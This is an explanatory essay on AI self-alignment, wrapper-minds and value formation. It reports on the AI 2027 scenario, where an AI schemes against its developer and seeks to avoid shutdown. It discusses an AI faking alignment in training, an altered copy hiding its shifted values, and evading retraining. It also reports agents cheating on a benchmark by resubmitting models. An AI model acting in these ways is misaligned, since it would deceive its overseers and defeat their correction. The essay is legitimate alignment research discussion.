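# Would a superintelligent AI find it easy to align itself, and would it then turn itself into a wrapper-mind?

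## What are a wrapper-mind and self-alignment?

Self-alignment is an AI's attempt to ensure that a changed version of itself, or a new system that it builds, will pursue the values it has now. A wrapper-mind is a mind whose every action is governed by one fixed goal that nothing can revise. Both ideas come from the study of superintelligence, which means AI that is much better than the best human at every kind of mental work. Some writers on AI predict that a superintelligent AI would find it easy to work out its own values and write them down, although people find it very hard to give an AI the values they choose. They predict that it would then rebuild itself as a wrapper-mind to serve those values.

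People have this difficulty because of how developers make AI. They train a neural network, a very large collection of numbers called weights, by adjusting the weights a little at a time until the network's outputs score well on whatever the developers measure. They do not write goals into the system. Something in the finished weights steers what it does, but nobody can yet reliably identify that something or choose it in advance. Writers disagree about whether an AI would do better with its own weights.

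### One goal around everything else

In June 2022 nostalgebraist, who writes about AI under that pseudonym, asked why so many discussions of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can take on any mental task a person can) assumed that it would pursue a fixed goal. The assumption is really a bundle of several:

- The AI has a single terminal goal. A terminal goal is something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a means to something else. Somebody who wants money only to pay the rent does not have money as a terminal goal.
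- The goal is a fixed part of the AI's structure. The AI's own thinking, left to itself, never changes it.
- The outermost loop of the AI's activity, the process that runs around all the others, is a search for whatever best serves the goal. Failing that, the AI at least behaves as though it had such a loop.
- This loop decides which of the AI's abilities to use at any moment, and how to use them.
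- Control runs one way only. Nothing that the inner parts learn or conclude can alter the goal.

The abilities inside the wrapper can be very powerful, and each can pursue a narrower aim. If an AI whose terminal goal is to make paperclips plays chess well, it does so because it has a routine that searches for winning moves, since the goal of making paperclips contains no advice about chess. The wrapper determines only whether a game is worth playing at this point and when to stop. It therefore explains what the AI uses its abilities for, but not where they came from.

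nostalgebraist questioned whether an AI would need the wrapper structure, since humans, the one species with general intelligence, developed it without a wrapper. Writers who expect AI to improve very fast often cite how quickly humans overtook other apes, yet people's goals change over the years, and people often permit or welcome the change. A sequel, *wrapper-minds are the enemy* (nostalgebraist, 2022), introduced the name "wrapper-minds" and argued that such minds would be a disaster for everyone else.

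"Wrapper-mind" describes how a mind is organised, not what its goal is or how simple that goal is. The goal can be complex, although the stock example, paperclips, suggests something crude. Any two goals can be combined into one formula, such as twice the number of paperclips plus the number of stamps, and a formula with ten thousand terms could cover friendship, music and fair trials in the same way. Vladimir Nesov made a related point in a comment under nostalgebraist's sequel. He wrote that the complexity of human values does not by itself set them apart from a wrapper-mind's goal, because on the standard view they would yield a much more detailed goal of the same kind. A mind with the ten-thousand-term formula would be a wrapper-mind because it could not reconsider the formula once it was in place.

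Donald Hobson, another commenter there, described the structure in decision theory terms as "a fixed constant utility function that doesn't depend on its inputs". A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Hobson also warned against assuming that a mind without this structure must be reasonable. He gave the example of an AI that makes paperclips until it sees a walrus wearing a hat, and from then on makes staples. Seeing the walrus changes its goal, but no argument would, and nobody would call the change growth. A mind can therefore lack a wrapper without being open to persuasion in the way people are.

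The boundary of the concept is a bit blurry. A commenter called Darcey imagined a paperclip-making AI with no built-in definition of a paperclip, which has to learn from people what paperclips are. It might find that people use paperclips to hold sheets of paper together, conclude that people and paper must continue to exist, and make bigger clips when people start clipping thicker bundles. This AI is probably a wrapper-mind by the definition above. Although its picture of a paperclip keeps changing, nothing it learns could lead it to drop the instruction to make whatever people mean by "paperclip".

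The definition of a wrapper-mind has to concern what goes on in the mind itself, and whether anything there can revise the mind's ultimate goal. If it depended only on behaviour, every mind would qualify and the term would be useless, because an observer with enough ingenuity can describe almost any behaviour as the pursuit of some fixed goal. Charlie Steiner, in the same discussion, compares this to the way a physicist can describe a changing universe with equations that never change.

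### A mind of many drives

A wrapper-mind is usually contrasted with a mind that has many separate drives. A drive is a learned tendency towards certain actions in certain situations; some writers call it a "heuristic" or "shard". The term "shard" comes from shard theory, an account of human values by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary by the AI safety research centre CHAI, illustrates the theory with a friend's smile.

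When someone sees a friend smile, the reward centre in the brain responds. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet or the idea of telling a joke, and similar thoughts become more likely in similar circumstances. After enough smiles, the person has a friendship drive, which is strong when the friend rings on a Friday evening and barely active while the person is filling in a tax return. Other drives, such as those towards sleep or finishing work due on Monday, form through different experiences and are active in different situations. Several drives may be active when the phone rings, and what the person does depends on which ones are active and how strongly. The person never has to consult a master goal that sets how many hours of sleep a friend's company is worth.

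The theory may be wrong about brains, but here it only has to describe one way a mind could be organised. Such a mind differs from a wrapper-mind in nearly every respect. It has many drives instead of one goal, each drive is strong in some situations and inactive in others, and experience keeps reshaping them. In a comment on nostalgebraist's sequel, Turner asked how wrapper-minds could be a good model of human values when the two seem to be opposites in these respects.

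A person with such drives can still plan years ahead and hold firm principles. But the drives compete with those principles and can override them, and a bad enough experience can change the principles themselves.

### Alignment with whom?

A system is aligned with somebody, so the word "aligned" means little until one says with whom. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the common definition of alignment as the process of making an AI's goals, values and behaviours consistent with what its human creators or operators intend. It adds that scientists still mostly do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's leading systems have. In practice, researchers therefore work on the behavioural part of the definition, and much of the field settles for "ensuring that AI behaves as intended".

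Self-alignment means aligning an AI's modified self or successor with the intentions of the AI as it is now. A successor is a later system that the AI builds or turns into. The earlier caveat also applies. If an AI has no coherent values now, its successor has nothing definite to be faithful to, and the AI would have to settle what it wants before it could pass its values on.

The values don't have to be good, or the ones people meant the AI to have. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, gives a clear example. A company called OpenBrain trains an AI called Agent-4 to follow a written specification of how it should behave, but the training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks, and Agent-4 ends up with different goals. The scenario describes these as "a complicated mess" of drives balanced against each other: to keep doing AI research, to grow in knowledge and influence, and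 to avoid being shut down. Agent-4 has almost no concern for what humans prefer. Its many copies work together, understand that their goals differ from the company's, and are willing to scheme against it.

If Agent-4 built a successor that shared its goals exactly, it would have fully succeeded at self-alignment, and OpenBrain would have a second badly misaligned system. An AI can succeed at self-alignment while being misaligned with people, and the better it is at self-alignment, the more closely its successors will share its misalignment.

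In the same scenario, Agent-4's predecessor, Agent-3, more or less tries to align Agent-4 to the company's specification. It fails for much the same reasons OpenBrain's staff did: it cannot tell well enough whether it has succeeded, and the decision-makers are not willing enough to give up performance for safety. This is not strictly self-alignment, because the target is the company's specification rather than Agent-3's own values, but it shows that an AI that takes over the job of building AI may also inherit the problem of aligning it. Gatlen argues in *AI 2027 Response* that the scenario underrates this problem, and that Agent-4 might be reluctant to create Agent-5 without solid guarantees about what Agent-5 would want.

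### What an AI would have to do

Self-modification is any change that an AI deliberately makes to its own workings, such as its weights, code, memory or guiding principles. For a mind made of many drives, keeping its values through such a change consists of three tasks.

An AI aligning itself would have to **find out what its values are**, because having a drive does not mean being able to describe it. The person in the example might truthfully say "I value my friends", but that leaves out when the drive is active, how strong it is, and what it would favour in a situation the person has never met. An AI whose drives lie in its weights would likewise have to work out what it cares about from the weights or from its own behaviour.

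Even in a complete and accurate list of drives, some may conflict. A person who wants both an evening out and finished work can decide afresh each Friday. An AI that wants to write down its values for a successor has to address such conflicts. It could rank the drives, specify how much of one to trade for another, give a procedure for deciding, or state explicitly that the question stays open.

An AI could know exactly what it values and still build a successor that values something slightly different. *Metagoals* (2024), a proposal for AI systems that modify themselves, distinguishes two standards for handling this problem. The first is goal stability, where the goals stay the same while the system remains reasonably free to change everything else. The second is moderated goal evolution, where the goals may change but the system controls how quickly. *Metagoals* works out conditions for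 both, but says that no general and realistic method will fully solve the problem.

An AI can do some of these tasks without doing the others. If it makes an exact copy of itself, it passes on its drives without having to understand them or resolve conflicts among them. Copying would therefore be an easy way to avoid those two tasks, at least until the AI wants a successor that is cleverer or built differently. An AI could also describe its drives perfectly and leave every conflict among them unresolved.

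Values can stay intact without being frozen. Somebody who values being open to argument would presumably want any successor they designed to be open to argument too. That would be successful self-alignment, but the successor would not be a wrapper-mind, because it could still change its mind about what matters. A wrapper-mind results only if the AI reduces its values to a single goal and puts that goal where nothing can revise it.

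### Made by training, or made by itself

A wrapper-mind could arise in two different ways, and people tend to conflate arguments about them. Training might produce one directly, so that the AI has a fixed goal and an outermost loop from the start. Or training might produce a mind with many drives, which then turns itself into a wrapper-mind or builds one and hands it control.

nostalgebraist's original question was mostly about why training by gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of weights) should produce this structure when natural selection did not produce it in humans. In a comment on nostalgebraist's sequel, Nesov moved the dispute to the other route. He wrote that the danger from AI probably begins with AGIs that are not wrapper-minds, and that the crux is whether they inevitably build or become wrapper-minds later. He was setting out the standard reasons for expecting this,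 and said afterwards that he did not necessarily accept them. Turner, who thinks wrapper-minds are extremely unlikely to come into existence, asked whether the training process was supposed to produce them or the networks were supposed to optimise themselves into them.

A wrapper-mind could come out of training, or a mind of many drives could turn itself into one, and the two possibilities call for different evidence. Researchers can investigate the first by looking for the structure in the systems that training produces. The second depends on what the mind could do and what it would want. A mind that came out of training as a wrapper-mind has only one terminal goal, so it has no conflict between terminal goals to settle. It also has an obvious reason to protect that goal, because a successor with a different goal would serve the present one less well. As nostalgebraist pointed out, that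 reason is sound but applies only to a mind that already has the structure. A mind of many drives would need some other reason to give them up for a single goal.

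## Why might alignment be easier for an AI working on itself than for people?

Writers who expect a superintelligent AI to rebuild itself around one goal tend to give their reasons in pieces. Put together, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A superintelligent AI can reverse-engineer its own mind well enough to find out what it values.
2. It can then state those values precisely.
3. It can build a system that pursues the values it has stated, either by changing itself or by making a successor.
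4. Building that system would serve its values better than staying as it is.
5. So it will build the system.

The first three premises are about ability. The fourth is about motive, and the conclusion also assumes that the AI acts on its motives. But an AI might be able to rebuild itself and prefer not to, or it might want to but not dare, like someone who wants an operation but can't find a surgeon they trust.

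The premises in the list don't yet imply a wrapper-mind, because a system that pursues the AI's values could also have many drives. For the argument to imply one, the premise about motive must be that the AI's values favour being reduced to one fixed goal. That is a much stronger claim than that they favour having a faithful successor.

### Where the pieces come from

Anna Salamon asked in *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options* whether almost any mind would become a "VNM-agent" once it was clever enough. A VNM-agent, named after John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is her term for something with a fixed utility function that always picks the option with the highest expected utility, which makes it similar to a wrapper-mind. She guessed that minds may have several stable forms to grow into.

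In the discussion underneath, from late December 2024, Steven Byrnes expected AGIs to be able to modify themselves in ways that humans find difficult, since there is "no magic-bullet super-Adderall for humans" (Adderall is a prescription stimulant). The opening comment there gives a motive for agents to keep their current preferences. Smart agents mostly modify themselves because they planned to, and they plan using the preferences they have at the time. A plan to stop caring about something would score badly by those preferences, so the agent is unlikely to carry it out.

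That is a decent reason for an AI to keep its values. But as the same commenter points out, it applies to nearly every want, including wanting to be helpful or to behave virtuously. An AI with many drives that reasoned this way would protect many of them.

Another commenter did worry that an AI could be pushed towards a single fixed goal. An AI that cares about results has reason to strengthen both its ability to get them and its inclination to pursue them. The stronger inclination gives it more reason to do the same again, and competition between AIs could have a similar effect. The commenter attributed the change to this feedback loop and explicitly denied that it would happen because it was "rational".

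Thane Ruthenis came closer to describing the conversion itself in the discussion under *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*. His post argues that training in sufficiently varied environments pushes an AI towards being a wrapper-mind for whatever the training rewards. A critic objected that a smart AI with some other goal could do just as well in training. Ruthenis replied that it could do so only by working out what the training rewards and deciding to act as a wrapper-mind for that, and would then have "self-modified into one at runtime". The critic answered that such an AI would only be pretending, and would pursue what it really wanted as soon as it could. The exchange shows how an AI could decide to behave like a wrapper-mind, but it would be adopting the trainer's goal while keeping its own values.

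The clearest comparison with people is in *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, a post its author labels as brainstorming. The author thinks that keeping an AGI aligned with itself while it improves "might be (probably would be)" easier than aligning it with human values. But the author also says that preserving one's goals through a large increase in intelligence is potentially hard, so the AGI's task could be easier than the one people face and still be very difficult.

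### What an AI would have that engineers lack

An AI that could read and edit its own weights would have no more access than its developers, who can already read and change all of them but don't understand what they do. A superintelligent AI might gain that understanding, but its advantage would then come from being a better researcher, and it would presumably be just as good at understanding another AI's weights. It would also be studying something as complicated as itself. If it kept learning during the study, its description of its values could be out of date by the time it finished.

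An AI could avoid that last problem by freezing a copy of itself. The ability to make copies is probably its most practical advantage over people, and a commenter called Buck raised it under *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*. An AI could alter one copy, put the altered and unaltered copies through a million situations, and look for differences in what they chose, which nobody can do with a human being. Another commenter there warned that copies are more like separate beings than one might expect, and that running several of them is dangerous if their conversations don't converge. If the altered copy insists that the change was an improvement and the original thinks it was a corruption, both have a claim to speak for the AI's values, and there is no third party to settle the matter. An altered copy whose values have shifted also has a reason to hide the shift,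 because the original might delete the copy.

People also have to get human values into a machine that came about in a completely different way from a human. A third commenter on the post expected future AGIs to have a substantially easier time because of inductive biases, the tendencies of a training process to produce one kind of mind when many kinds would fit the training data equally well. On this view, any two machine-learning processes produce minds that resemble each other far more than either resembles a human mind, and the same is probably true of their goals. An AI that wants a successor like itself would therefore be aiming for something close to what training tends to produce anyway.

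This seems right, but alignment could be easier for the AI than for people and still be hard. The AI's own values may also be as tangled as a person's. If they consist of hundreds of drives that depend on the situation and sometimes conflict, the AI would still have to make sense of them, even though it wouldn't have to translate human values.

The remaining advantage is that the AI can use its own judgement as the standard. Engineers have to guess what people want, argue about it, and check their guesses with surveys and ratings. An AI that wants to know whether it would approve of a successor can just consider the question. On some questions its verdict may even be final. If it has thought hard about a description of a possible successor and likes it, there may be no further fact that could make its verdict right or wrong.

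The AI can still be wrong about whether its successor will match the description, because that is a prediction about how a new system will behave in untested circumstances. If its judgement is flawed, checking the work with the same judgement will not reveal the flaw. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, develops this worry for projects in which people use one AI to help align the next. Even if the AI does not sabotage the work, the research could look compelling but contain critical errors that neither the people nor the AI detect. These errors are likely to be systematic because many tasks in alignment research are fuzzy and hard to supervise. An AI working alone on itself would have the same problem, without people to help check the work.

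### The genie that knows and doesn't care

Suppose you ask a genie to make you happy and it connects you to a permanent dopamine drip. The genie may know exactly what you meant and not care. A common reply to such stories leaves out this possibility. It holds that a genie stupid enough to misunderstand the wish would be too stupid to be dangerous, and a clever one would know what you meant.

An AI's knowledge of human values is like any other knowledge, in that what the AI does with it depends on what it wants. A good con artist may understand what a lonely widower longs for better than the man's children do, and use this to empty his bank account. A critic commenting on Ruthenis's *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds* goes further, arguing that an AI could know the exact code of its developers' reward function, not care about that function, and use what it knows to avoid further training.

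Developers might try to get round this by building in an instruction to adopt human values as soon as the AI is clever enough to understand them. But they would have to do so while the AI was still too weak to grasp what they meant, so in practice they would be giving it a rough stand-in for "human values", made of whatever signs of good behaviour they could specify. The superintelligence that grows out of this AI will understand what the developers meant, but may keep following the stand-in because that is what it cares about.

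An AI is in a better position to align itself than people are to align it, because it already cares about its own values. People have to get the AI both to understand their values and to care about them. If the AI works out that it values music, nobody has to persuade it to care about music, since that drive was affecting what it did before it could describe it.

This asymmetry makes the AI want to pass on its values, but it doesn't show the AI how. A successor could understand those values in every detail and still be as indifferent to them as the genie was to yours. The AI would then have the same problem with its successor that people have with AI.

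Some AIs may not have the motive either. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* notes that people differ a lot in how much they mind their goals changing. Some are horrified by wireheading (stimulating the brain's reward system directly), and others think it sounds great. AIs of roughly human ability might vary as well.

### Can AI systems already do alignment work?

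There is now some direct evidence about the ability to build a system with the right values, though it comes from AIs working on other AIs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could find training methods that remove specific faults from a model. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, a model from the AI company Anthropic, where Kirchner works and Chen was on a fellowship programme. They dealt with ten faults:

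| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's belief instead of sticking to the truth |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in an adversarial disguise |
| Prompt injection | Obeys an instruction hidden in material it is processing |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
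| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group drive what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know |

For each failure, four agents first surveyed the existing research. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and sent its code to a monitor that checked for rule-breaking. The code trained a small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate evaluator scored the result. The agents shared scores and code so they could build on each other's work. They were not allowed to train the small model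 to imitate a stronger one.

The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model whose score rose from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, would have closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed across three to five tests, so a method that failed to improve even one test score got zero overall. Chen and colleagues also excluded methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

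The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each one, their top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen, and the chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. But when agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The contest was uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't claim otherwise. The people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method was also the best of roughly 150, so some of its lead is luck. Still, 30 further runs that started from the human ideas did no better than 30 where the agents chose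 their own direction.

A smaller experiment comes closer to an AI aligning its successor. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with all of Anthropic's training, scored 72%.

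AI systems can already do a useful part of alignment research, including on a model a little more capable than themselves. This counts against the view that a much cleverer AI would be helpless at building what it wants. But people chose the ten faults in the study and supplied the tests, and none of the agents had to work out its own values. The agents also did the work because someone gave them the task, so the study has no bearing on whether an AI would want to rebuild itself.

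Fixing a fault is also a different kind of task from preserving a set of values. You can test for sycophancy once you know what it looks like, but to show that a successor has kept all your values, you need to show that none are missing, including ones you never thought to list. The closest the study comes to this is its check that training had not damaged the models' other abilities. That check covered three areas, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the methods may have harmed abilities they did not measure. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, which a self-improving AI would presumably want to do a lot of.

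Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score. They caught these cases through monitoring after the fact, and warn that the agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection. An AI that assigned part of its self-alignment to copies or helpers would need to watch for the same kind of cheating.

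### Cheap, certain, or in time

People who call self-alignment "trivial" for a superintelligence could mean any of three very different things: that it would take little effort, that it would be certain to succeed, or that the AI would have solved it before it mattered.

The easiest advantage to believe is that an AI's attempts would be cheap. The automated researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid their human participants $150 an hour, and a superintelligence with the future at stake could afford to spend far more. But cheap attempts help only if the AI can tell good ones from bad ones. If it tries ten thousand designs for a successor and keeps the one with the best test score, that design may be the most faithful, or it may be the one whose faults the tests are worst at detecting.

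Certainty is much harder to reach, particularly for an AI that expects to change itself many times. If each change has an independent 99% chance of preserving its values, the chance that they survive a hundred changes is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 99.9% per change, it is about 90%.

The AI might build a successor without being certain that it would be faithful. Suppose that, by the AI's own values, staying as it is would be worth 60, a faithful and more capable successor 100, and an unfaithful one nothing. The AI should then build the successor if it thinks the chance of it being faithful is above 60%. If staying as it is would be worth 95, that chance would have to be above 95%. An AI that is already doing well by its own values therefore has less reason to risk rebuilding itself.

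The timing is where the argument looks weakest to me-

 the premises are about what a superintelligence can do, but the AI that first faces the problem may not be one yet. It may have to change itself a great deal in order to become superintelligent, and it has to get those changes right with the abilities it has beforehand. Developers who hope that a finished superintelligence will tell them how to build it safely are in much the same position.

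*AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem* leaves open whether an AI will be capable of preserving its goals by the time they are stable and it wants to preserve them. If it is, it can then improve itself safely. If it wants to preserve its goals well before it knows how, one commenter suggests that it would choose slower kinds of improvement, such as learning more or acquiring more hardware, over creating new versions of itself. Learning also carries some risk for a mind with many drives, because experience shaped those drives in the first place.

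The AI may not be able to go slowly. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because harder failures may appear only over days of activity, while feedback on capability is easier to get. Another commenter on the post considers a world where several competing AIs must each balance faster self-improvement against keeping their values stable. An AI that refused to change itself until it had solved this problem could then fall behind one that accepted some drift in its values.

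## Could an AI work out what its own values are?

An AI that wants to pass on its values first has to find out what they are. In *Value Formation* (2022), Thane Ruthenis gives a step-by-step toy model of how it might do so. Ruthenis ran no experiments, and reasons from how training works and from what people notice when they examine themselves. The model starts with a mind that has many drives and ends with one that has a few general goals. Ruthenis calls the reasoning that leads from the drives to the goals value compilation.

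### A planner that cannot read the drives

The AI in the model has a world-model, which is a picture of the world made up of variables joined by cause and effect, such as the position of an atom or whether there is a spider in the room. The AI also has drives, each of which responds to a few of these variables by pushing the AI toward certain actions. During training it then acquires a planner, which Ruthenis calls General-Purpose Search, or GPS. Given a variable and a target for it, the planner looks for the actions that would bring the variable as close to the target as possible.

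In symbols, with the planner simplified to a single variable:

h: Mₛ → Aₛ

GPS(M, x, d) → the actions that make |x − d| smallest

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| M | The AI's world-model |
| Mₛ | The part of the world-model that a drive responds to |
| Aₛ | The actions that the drive can push for |
| h | The drive itself, which takes Mₛ as input and gives Aₛ as output |
| D | The drive's activation strength, a number for how hard it pushes at the moment |
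| x | A variable in the world-model |
| d | The target value for x |
| G | A goal, written ⟨x, d⟩: keep x as close to d as possible |
| GΣ | The AI's goals after it has combined them |

The planner can't read the drives. Training added each drive because it improved the AI's score, and nothing rewarded the AI for keeping its drives in a readable form. The drives share only the world-model and a channel that receives their activation strengths and resolves conflicts between them. The planner can tell from this channel that a drive is pushing hard for something, but not why.

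Ruthenis gives the example of someone camping in an unfamiliar forest who hears a crunching noise at night. The camper is alarmed and turns towards the sound before thinking about it. To find out what the alarm is for, the camper can recall past occasions and ask what set it off and what happened next. The planner would do the same with the AI's drives, recording when each one activates, which others activate with it or suppress it, and how the world changes when the AI acts on it.

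The planner can also imagine situations, which is faster than waiting for the right ones to come up. The world-model can already predict what would happen in a made-up scene, and the planner can check which drives respond. People do this when they use thought experiments to test their moral reactions. The camper might imagine the same noise at noon, or in a hotel, and notice no alarm. The camper could then reasonably guess that the alarm exists to prevent an ambush by a predator, which gives a goal ⟨chance of an ambush, zero⟩.

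Making the goal explicit lets the camper do things the alarm alone could not, such as choosing a campsite away from a noisy waterfall or teaching a child what to listen for. But the goal is still a guess, and Ruthenis acknowledges that the planner has no way to confirm that it has understood a drive correctly.

The goal may also differ from the one the AI's developers intended. If they rewarded it for winning at chess, hoping to make it good at planning in general, it might correctly conclude that it values winning at chess.

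A commenter who argued from shard theory doubted that the drives would stay so hard to read. In the commenter's view, an AI that learns to predict what it will observe should also learn to predict itself. Otherwise it would be like a shopper who plans to leave the shop and is surprised, time after time, to end up staring at the doughnuts. Ruthenis replied that another part of the AI would be modelling the drives from the outside, and the drives themselves would be no easier to read. The AI gets better at predicting itself either way, so the disagreement hardly matters to whether it could discover its values. But a shopper who can predict the stop at the doughnuts still has to decide whether it reveals something they value or a weakness they want to lose.

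### From many drives to a few goals

Once the planner has inferred a goal for each drive, it uses those goals to infer broader ones. Suppose one drive keeps the variable x₁ near its target, another does the same for x₂, and together they keep a third variable, x₃, steady. The planner can guess that both drives were there to control x₃, and start controlling x₃ directly. In the model, the new goal is about as strong as the two old ones combined.

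The AI then stops caring about x₁ and x₂ for their own sake. *Value Formation* gives the example of a vain man who grew up rich and loves expensive cars and silk pillows. On reflection he decides that what he values is high status, and he would then happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne. His younger self, who loved the cars themselves, would not have understood the exchange.

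Some goals have no such connection. Ruthenis contrasts a taste in fruit with a view on the Oxford comma, and accepts that a mind might never find anything that unites them. It can keep both, but if they conflict, it has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

The planner settles conflicts by using activation strengths as a measure of how badly things are going. In the model, a drive's strength rises as its variable moves away from the target, so the planner looks for the plan with the lowest expected total. Take someone who has work to finish on a Friday evening when a friend rings, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that the two drives would end up with these strengths:

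| Plan | Friendship drive | Work drive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go out all evening | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| Stay in and work | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Go out for an hour | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The planner would choose to go out for an hour. If the friend lived two hours away and a short visit was impossible, it would stay in. Ruthenis could not find a compact general rule for such conflicts, partly because so much depends on whether a goal can be half achieved.

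Adding up the strengths assumes that they are on the same scale, and in the model they need not be. One drive's strength might range from 0 to 10 and another's from 30 to 500, so the first would always lose. Training adjusted these numbers so that the right drive would usually win in the situations that came up. A high number may mean that the drive matters a lot, or only that it had strong competitors. An AI that read all the numbers correctly would still have to decide whether to treat them as a measure of importance.

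If two goals are completely opposed, the weaker one may lose all its influence. Before accepting that, the planner can take a merged goal apart, which Ruthenis calls decompiling. For example, a smoker who also wants to stay healthy might realise that smoking was a way to relax and feel cool, and then find that a stylish fidget toy does both.

The planner repeats these steps, treating each new set of goals as clues to the next. The camper's wish to avoid ambushes might become a wish to avoid death, which might later combine with a concern for family and tribe into a wish for people to prosper. The process may end with a single goal or with a short list of goals that can't be combined further. A mind might not want to go all the way to one goal, but even a partial compilation would describe its values much more briefly than a list of every drive.

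### The order of experience

The result can depend on which drives the planner learns about first. Ruthenis illustrates this with someone who has three drives of equal strength: they enjoy looking at spiders, they enjoy learning about spider biology, and they want to run away when a spider is near. They live where spiders are rare but find plenty of pictures and articles online, so they conclude "I like spiders", move to a country full of them, and are shocked to feel afraid.

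For example, suppose each drive has a strength of 1 and activates the following number of times in a year. Suppose also that the person reconsiders their values once a year and weights each drive in proportion to how often it has activated. These numbers and this rule are invented too.

| | Looking | Learning | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year at home | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| A year abroad | 100 | 100 | 100 |
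| Both years | 200 | 200 | 101 |

Anna spends the first year at home. Fear accounts for 1 of her 201 reactions to spiders, or about 0.5%, so she ignores it and merges the other two drives into "I like spiders", with a strength of about 2. When she moves abroad, her fear has a strength of 1, about half that of the merged value. She may suppress the fear or settle on liking spiders from a distance.

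Ben has the same three drives but spends his first year abroad. Fear accounts for 100 of his 300 reactions, which is too many to ignore. He concludes that spiders are quite interesting but make him very uneasy. He spends his second year at home, where almost nothing happens to change his mind.

Anna and Ben started with identical drives, and after two years they have had the same number of each reaction. They still have different values, because Anna built a value out of two drives before she discovered the third. Two copies of an AI could disagree about their values in the same way if they started work in different places.

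An AI might avoid Anna's mistake by using its imagination. She rarely felt her fear at home only because spiders were rare there, but it was always as strong as her other two drives. If she had vividly imagined a spider on her pillow, she might have discovered the fear without leaving the house. An AI could imagine millions of such scenes, although it would still have to think of the right ones.

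It also matters whether the AI keeps learning. Ruthenis suggests that in people a merged value grows into a drive of its own and takes over the rewards that maintained the original drives, which may then fade. After twenty years, Anna might no longer have a separate enjoyment of spider pictures. An AI with frozen weights would keep its original drives, so it could undo a bad compilation and start again. Ruthenis thinks such an AI might reach the same result regardless of the order in which it saw the evidence, if it were superintelligent by the time it finished. An AI that learns continuously from experience would lose much of this advantage over people.

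### When a valued thing turns out not to exist

An AI may also discover that something it values is not what it thought. AI researchers call this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a mind believes the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an AI that has to keep part of a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal may refer to something missing from its new picture of the world.

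de Blanc proposed to solve the problem by translation. Let O₀ be the set of states in the old picture of the world, O₁ the set in the new one, and U the AI's utility function over the old states. The AI needs a map φ (phi) from new states to old ones. It can then value a new state by finding the old state that corresponds to it and looking up its utility:

value of a new state s = U(φ(s))

If s corresponds partly to one old state and partly to another, φ gives a probability for each and the AI takes the average. To find φ, de Blanc searched for maps in both directions between the two pictures that made their predictions match as closely as possible, both about what will happen after each action and about what the AI will see.

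He tried this on an AI that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best map from ten runs of the search matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the new middle position almost evenly between the old second and third positions. The AI would therefore still go to the right-hand end, which is what most people would expect.

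Other goals would translate less exactly. If the AI had wanted to stand in the third position of four, the same map would make the fourth position of five worth 1 and the middle position worth about 0.5, so an all-or-nothing goal would gain a second-best option. The search also found several different maps that small changes couldn't improve, so the translation could depend on where the search began. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computing for large ontologies.

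The map also can't take into account why the AI wanted to be at the right-hand end, because the utility function records only the place. In a corridor of four positions, the AI would go there whether it wanted to reach an exit at that end or to be three steps from the left-hand end. In the longer corridor, it should go to the right-hand end if it wanted the exit, but stop one position before the end if it wanted to be three steps from the left.

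Value compilation gives an AI more to work with, because the AI can return to the drives it built the value from. Ruthenis describes a believer who loses their faith and asks why God mattered to them. If it was because they wanted a higher purpose and a community, they can look for both elsewhere. Often the change is smaller. Somebody who cares about people can learn that people are made of cells and care about them just as much. Somebody who cared about souls may decide that minds were what mattered.

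This doesn't guarantee that the AI will end up with similar values. If many of its values depended on the thing that turned out not to exist, it may have to compile most of them again, and Ruthenis expects the result could be very different. If the original drives were themselves about something unreal, the AI has nothing more basic to go back to and may have to suppress or ignore those drives. A superintelligent AI will probably discover a lot that its early picture of the world left out, so it can expect some crises of this kind.

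### Is there a fact to find?

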